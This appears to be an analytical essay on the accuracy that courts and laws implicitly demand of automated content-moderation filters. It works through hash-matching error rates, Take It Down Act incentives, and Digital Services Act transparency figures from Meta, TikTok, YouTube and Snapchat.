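The draft let developers choose their own test data and set no ratio of illegal to harmless items. That ratio can make a tool look more precise than it is in use. The filter in the report's first example, which had 9 percent precision, would reach 99.9 percent on a test set that was half illegal. Its false positive rate would be 0.1 percent in both cases, so Ofcom was right to require that measure explicitly.

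The legal obstacle to independent testing is weaker for hashes than for classifiers. A perceptual hash works the same way on lawful and illegal pictures, so Ofcom could have required a test like the one by Kazempourradi and colleagues, on lawful pictures chosen to resemble what people share, without anyone handling abuse material. Testing a classifier for new abuse images requires real examples, and the National Crime Agency's question about who may hold them is hard to answer.

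## What accuracy the duties assume

Ofcom's scoring scheme rewards a developer for documenting a tool's errors but sets no maximum for them. Court orders and laws elsewhere set no maximum either, and most do not mention accuracy. But they imply a tolerance for each kind of error, because they determine what a platform has to catch, whether a person must check, and who pays when the software is wrong. The tolerances in the last column of the table are inferred from the texts, and no court or legislature has stated them.

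| Duty | What the platform must catch | Human check | Who bears a wrong block | Who bears a missed copy | Implied tolerance (inference from the text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJEU, *Glawischnig-Piesczek* | Identical posts and nearly identical wording | A court cannot demand an independent assessment | The user | The victim, and the host if it breaches the order | Very few wrong matches, but no allowance for lawful quotation |
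| EU copyright directive, Article 17 | Works that rightsholders have identified | After a complaint | The uploader, until the complaint succeeds | The rightsholder, and the platform if its efforts fell short | Some missed copies, almost no lawful uploads blocked |
| Frankfurt order for Künast (under appeal) | Every version of the false quotation | Possibly, as a last step | The user | Künast and Meta | Few missed versions; wrong flags matter less if a person sees them |
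| *Russmedia* | Advertisements with other people's sensitive data | Identity check | The advertiser | The person described, and the site | Almost no misses, many wrongly refused advertisements |
| Paris order for Barrière | Gambling advertisements that meet three conditions | None beyond Meta's existing review | The advertiser | Barrière | Many misses, few wrong blocks |
| Delhi directions | Reported intimate images in search results | None | The website and its visitors | The victim, and the search engine, which loses its legal protection | Few misses, no limit on wrong blocks |
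| US Take It Down Act | The reported image and known identical copies | None | The uploader | The victim, and the platform, which risks a penalty | Many wrong removals; altered copies mostly fall outside the duty |
| UK hash-matching code | Matches with listed intimate images | First match of an unverified hash | The uploader, until an appeal succeeds | The victim, and the service if its system is inadequate | Both kinds of error, in a balance the service chooses |

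In most rows, a missed copy can cost the platform money, while a wrong block mainly harms others. Article 17 is the main exception because it also requires the platform to keep lawful uploads available.

A rough calculation shows how far this can push a company. A platform that considers only its own costs will remove a reported picture when

*q* × expected penalty > (1 − *q*) × cost of a wrong removal,

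where *q* is the chance that the report is valid. The maximum penalty under the Take It Down Act is $53,088. Suppose the FTC pursues one missed removal in 100, so the expected penalty is about $531, and a wrong removal costs the platform $50 in staff time and lost goodwill. Removal then pays whenever *q* exceeds 8.6 percent, which means accepting about ten wrong removals for each correct one. If the FTC pursued every case, the platform would accept more than a thousand. The $50 and the one in 100 are invented, but the platform's tolerance for wrong removals would be high under most plausible values.

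### From an error rate to wrong blocks a day

Meta reports that people produce "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. At the low end, that is 200 billion, or about 2.2 billion a day, nearly all of it harmless. Suppose a court orders Meta to block one photograph, users post 100 copies of it a day, and the filter catches them all. Suppose also that each reviewer decides ten flags an hour and works eight hours a day.

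| False positive rate per upload | Wrong blocks a day | Share of blocks that are correct | Reviewers needed to check every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2.2 million | 0.005% | 27,500 |
| One in a million | 2,200 | 4% | 29 |
| One in a billion | 2 | 98% | 2 |

Meta (2025) reports that roughly 40,000 people work on safety and security at the company. At a rate of one in a thousand, a single stay-down order would occupy more than two thirds of them.

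A rule that allows no independent assessment needs accuracy close to that in the last row, because the software has to be reliable without a reviewer. A cryptographic hash achieves this easily but misses every compressed copy. A perceptual hash set to one false match in ten million comparisons, as in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, would block about 220 unrelated pictures a day, more than two for each real copy. Meta would have to either tighten the match threshold, and so miss more altered copies, or add conditions as the Paris judge did.

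These rates are per upload, however long the list is. A filter that instead erred once in a billion comparisons would wrongly flag about 900,000 uploads a day when checking against the 408,000 items in GIFCT's database, if errors were independent. An expert who tells a judge that a tool errs once in a billion times should therefore specify whether that means per upload or per comparison.

No false positive rate is enough on its own to satisfy a rule that requires platforms to spare lawful content. If 5 of the 100 daily copies appear in news reports or complaints, a filter that never confused two pictures would still block those 5. A filter with a false positive rate of one in a million could comply if 29 people read every flagged post with its caption, but without human review even a rate of one in a billion would not be enough. The CJEU's judgment on Article 17 treats complaint procedures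 as a safeguard, so it probably tolerates occasional mistakes, but it also rules out filters that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. The German thresholds reduce the number of lawful posts at risk without human review, because they exempt short extracts whether or not the match is correct.

### What platforms publish under Article 15

Real error rates would help a court choose between these rows. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language.

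At first the companies chose their own indicators. For the first half of 2025, Meta reported an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram together. The rate is the share of items its software acted on that Meta had restored by the end of July. Meta cautioned that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

For ordinary posts on Facebook, the overturn rate was above the overall 4.1 percent in all 24 languages. It ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese, and some widely spoken languages also had high rates, including Italian (23.1 percent) and Spanish (20.6 percent). Because the rate for posts is higher than the overall rate in every language, the overall rate must include many items that Meta rarely restores. These probably include accounts, since Facebook's software closed 105 million of them in those six months.

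Average accuracy also depends on the mix of posts. Facebook's software removed 19.3 million posts in the EU in that period, of which 10.9 million were spam. The number of posts Meta restored after complaints equalled about 1 percent of removals for spam and about 7 percent of removals under its rules on dangerous organisations and individuals, though some of the restored posts had been removed earlier. An average dominated by spam is of little use to a judge considering a filter for war footage or political images.

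According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, common templates for transparency reports have applied since July 2025, and platforms published the first harmonised reports in February 2026. The templates include fields for precision, recall and accuracy, which is the share of all items, flagged or not, that the software judged correctly. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports of the eight largest social networks.

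The three measures together reveal what each company tested. If they describe the same set of items, the share of violating items in that set is

share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision].

The last column applies this formula to the published figures for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Violating share the figures imply |
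|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 100%, rounded | At most about 1% |
| YouTube, users' content | 86.4% | 0.15% | 98.9% | About 1% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 91.8% | About 96% |

Facebook and YouTube seem to have measured their software on something like ordinary uploads, and TikTok on material almost all of which broke its rules. TikTok's precision would be much lower on ordinary uploads, just as a filter's precision is lower on a photo-storage service than on an adult site, because a smaller share of the material is what the filter is meant to catch.

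TikTok's recall figure probably measures the share of its removals that software made, so a video that nobody found would not count as missed. Social Media Today quotes the company as reporting, for the same period, that its systems dealt with 93.8 percent of all violating content without human review, which exactly matches the recall figure. TikTok also described 97.6 percent of automated decisions as "confirmed as correct", which could mean that a person checked them or that no appeal succeeded.

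YouTube's recall of 0.15 percent cannot be taken literally either. The company reported taking 29.95 million actions against users' content on its own initiative. If software took even half of them, that recall would imply about 8.6 billion violating items in six months. YouTube also gave ranges where the template asks for averages, so the single values are approximate. Its accuracy of 98.9 percent is uninformative, since a filter that flagged nothing would score about the same if 1 percent of uploads broke the rules. For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96 percent.

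Snapchat's figures are inconsistent. A precision of 94 percent and a recall of 95 percent imply an accuracy of at least about 89.6 percent on the same items, but Snapchat reported 84 percent. It must have used different items for different measures or averaged them in different ways.

Facebook's 52 percent recall is the most believable of these figures, partly because it is unflattering. It suggests that automation misses nearly half of what breaks Facebook's rules, but it covers classifiers as well as matching, so it is weak evidence of how well matching catches copies of one known picture. Meta's precision figures also depend on what Meta counts. It reported 96 percent for automated moderation in the EU in late 2025, but about 91 percent for all removals on Facebook worldwide at the end of June 2026, which implies more than twice as many mistakes per removal.

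Even a precise filter wrongly removes many uploads at TikTok's scale. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today's coverage of the company's newest report. If its precision was still 97.6 percent, about 2.3 million of those automatic removals were wrong, or some 13,000 a day.

### Checking the figures from outside

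Trujillo and colleagues could not judge the posts themselves, so they compared the reports with the EU's Transparency Database, in which platforms must record each decision to restrict content. They collected 630 million records from the eight networks. The two sources should agree on the number of actions a company took on its own initiative under its own rules, but TikTok reported 258.7 million in one and 169.2 million in the other. X reported 20.9 million such actions but recorded none in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no records as fully automated.

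Because of these gaps, outsiders cannot verify even the number of decisions behind an error rate, though the gaps do not prove that anyone's precision figure is wrong. The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead, which Trujillo and colleagues treat as an error, though Snapchat explained that it generally does not track the language of posts.

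Dispute bodies set up under the Digital Services Act give an outside judgement on individual posts. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, they overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of resolved disputes. Euronews (2026) reports that one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned 70 percent of 1,400 decisions not to remove reported hate speech. People choose which cases to bring, so neither percentage is the platforms' overall error rate. The bodies' decisions do not bind the platforms, and Meta implemented the outcome in only 32 percent of the Facebook disputes in its 2025 report.

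Platforms also measure most errors against their own rules, which limits what a court can learn about lawful speech from Article 15 reports. *Stellungnahme gemäß § 27a BVerfGG* (2026), a submission to the Federal Constitutional Court by the German digital policy association D64, analysed 5.2 billion entries in the Transparency Database. Platforms cited a breach of their terms in 99.53 percent of entries and illegality in 0.17 percent. D64 notes that the two overlap, since the terms usually forbid illegal content as well. But the terms also forbid much legal content, and removing a lawful nude photograph counts as a correct decision if the platform bans nudity.

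### Stating error rates in an order

Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals cannot show whether moderation is accurate, because measuring accuracy requires someone to judge whether the decisions were right. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals increased, but the figures don't show how many there were.

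Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who used to work on trust and safety data at the design company Canva, wants the largest platforms to publish precision and recall in their yearly risk reports. Audits and researchers' access to internal data could supply more evidence. Meta's precision estimates and the new templates are a step towards this, but as the TikTok and YouTube figures show, a percentage means little unless the company describes what it tested.

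Courts could ask for similar evidence before they approve an automatic filter. Keller found that nobody in the Austrian case had a reason to tell the judge how often filters fail, and a court-appointed expert would have one. The test could be simple. Before Meta fully launches a new matching tool, it runs the tool without letting it remove anything, logs what the tool would have done, and has people assess the results. A judge could order the same kind of trial for the content in dispute.

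One objection is that victims cannot wait for experts. How long a trial takes depends on the platform's size. If a trial of *n* harmless uploads produces no false match, the actual false-match rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95 percent confidence, assuming the uploads are typical and independent. Meta receives three million uploads in about two minutes, so in principle it could demonstrate a rate below one in a million in that time. Demonstrating a rate below one in a billion would take three billion uploads, or about 33 hours. A forum with 10,000 uploads a day would need 300 days to demonstrate a rate below one in a million, so requiring proof there would in practice amount to a refusal.

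Courts could avoid the delay by following the Paris case, in which the judge ordered a filter within days, then narrowed the order three months later, after hearing Meta. For intimate images, a court could order platforms to hide matches immediately and have a person review them, and allow blocking without review only after a trial.

Platforms can also game fixed accuracy targets. A platform that must reach 99 percent precision can tighten its threshold and let altered copies through, which leaves the victim worse off. It can also choose a test set full of violating material, on which almost any tool looks precise. An order would therefore need to set a minimum recall as well. The expert could measure recall by planting altered copies of the forbidden picture, as the laboratory benchmarks do, without telling the platform which alterations to expect.

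Facebook raised a different objection in 2019, when experts it had commissioned asked it to publish precision and recall. According to Davy, it replied that ambiguous cases would complicate these measures, although it already used them internally. The objection is weak when the question is whether two files show the same photograph, but much stronger for Künast's meme, because reviewers could disagree about whether a reworded version makes the same claim. The measured error rate would then depend on who judged it.

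Davy also warns against writing detailed metrics into legislation, because companies need to revise their measures when unexpected cases appear. A judge who fixed a percentage for several years would have the same problem. Regular audits are more flexible. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to undergo an audit at least once a year, but KPMG (2026), an audit firm, finds that content moderation and transparency reporting remain difficult even as results improve. A yearly audit would also catch a bad database entry long after the entry had caused most of its removals of lawful posts.

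Courts and regulators can set time limits without an agreed metric. The Paris order ran for twelve months, and the UK code makes services review their settings every six months. If an order expired, the victim would have to go back to court, a burden that judges in Luxembourg and Delhi wanted to lift. An order could instead continue unless the platform asked to end it, and the platform, as the only party with the data, would have to file its figures at each renewal.
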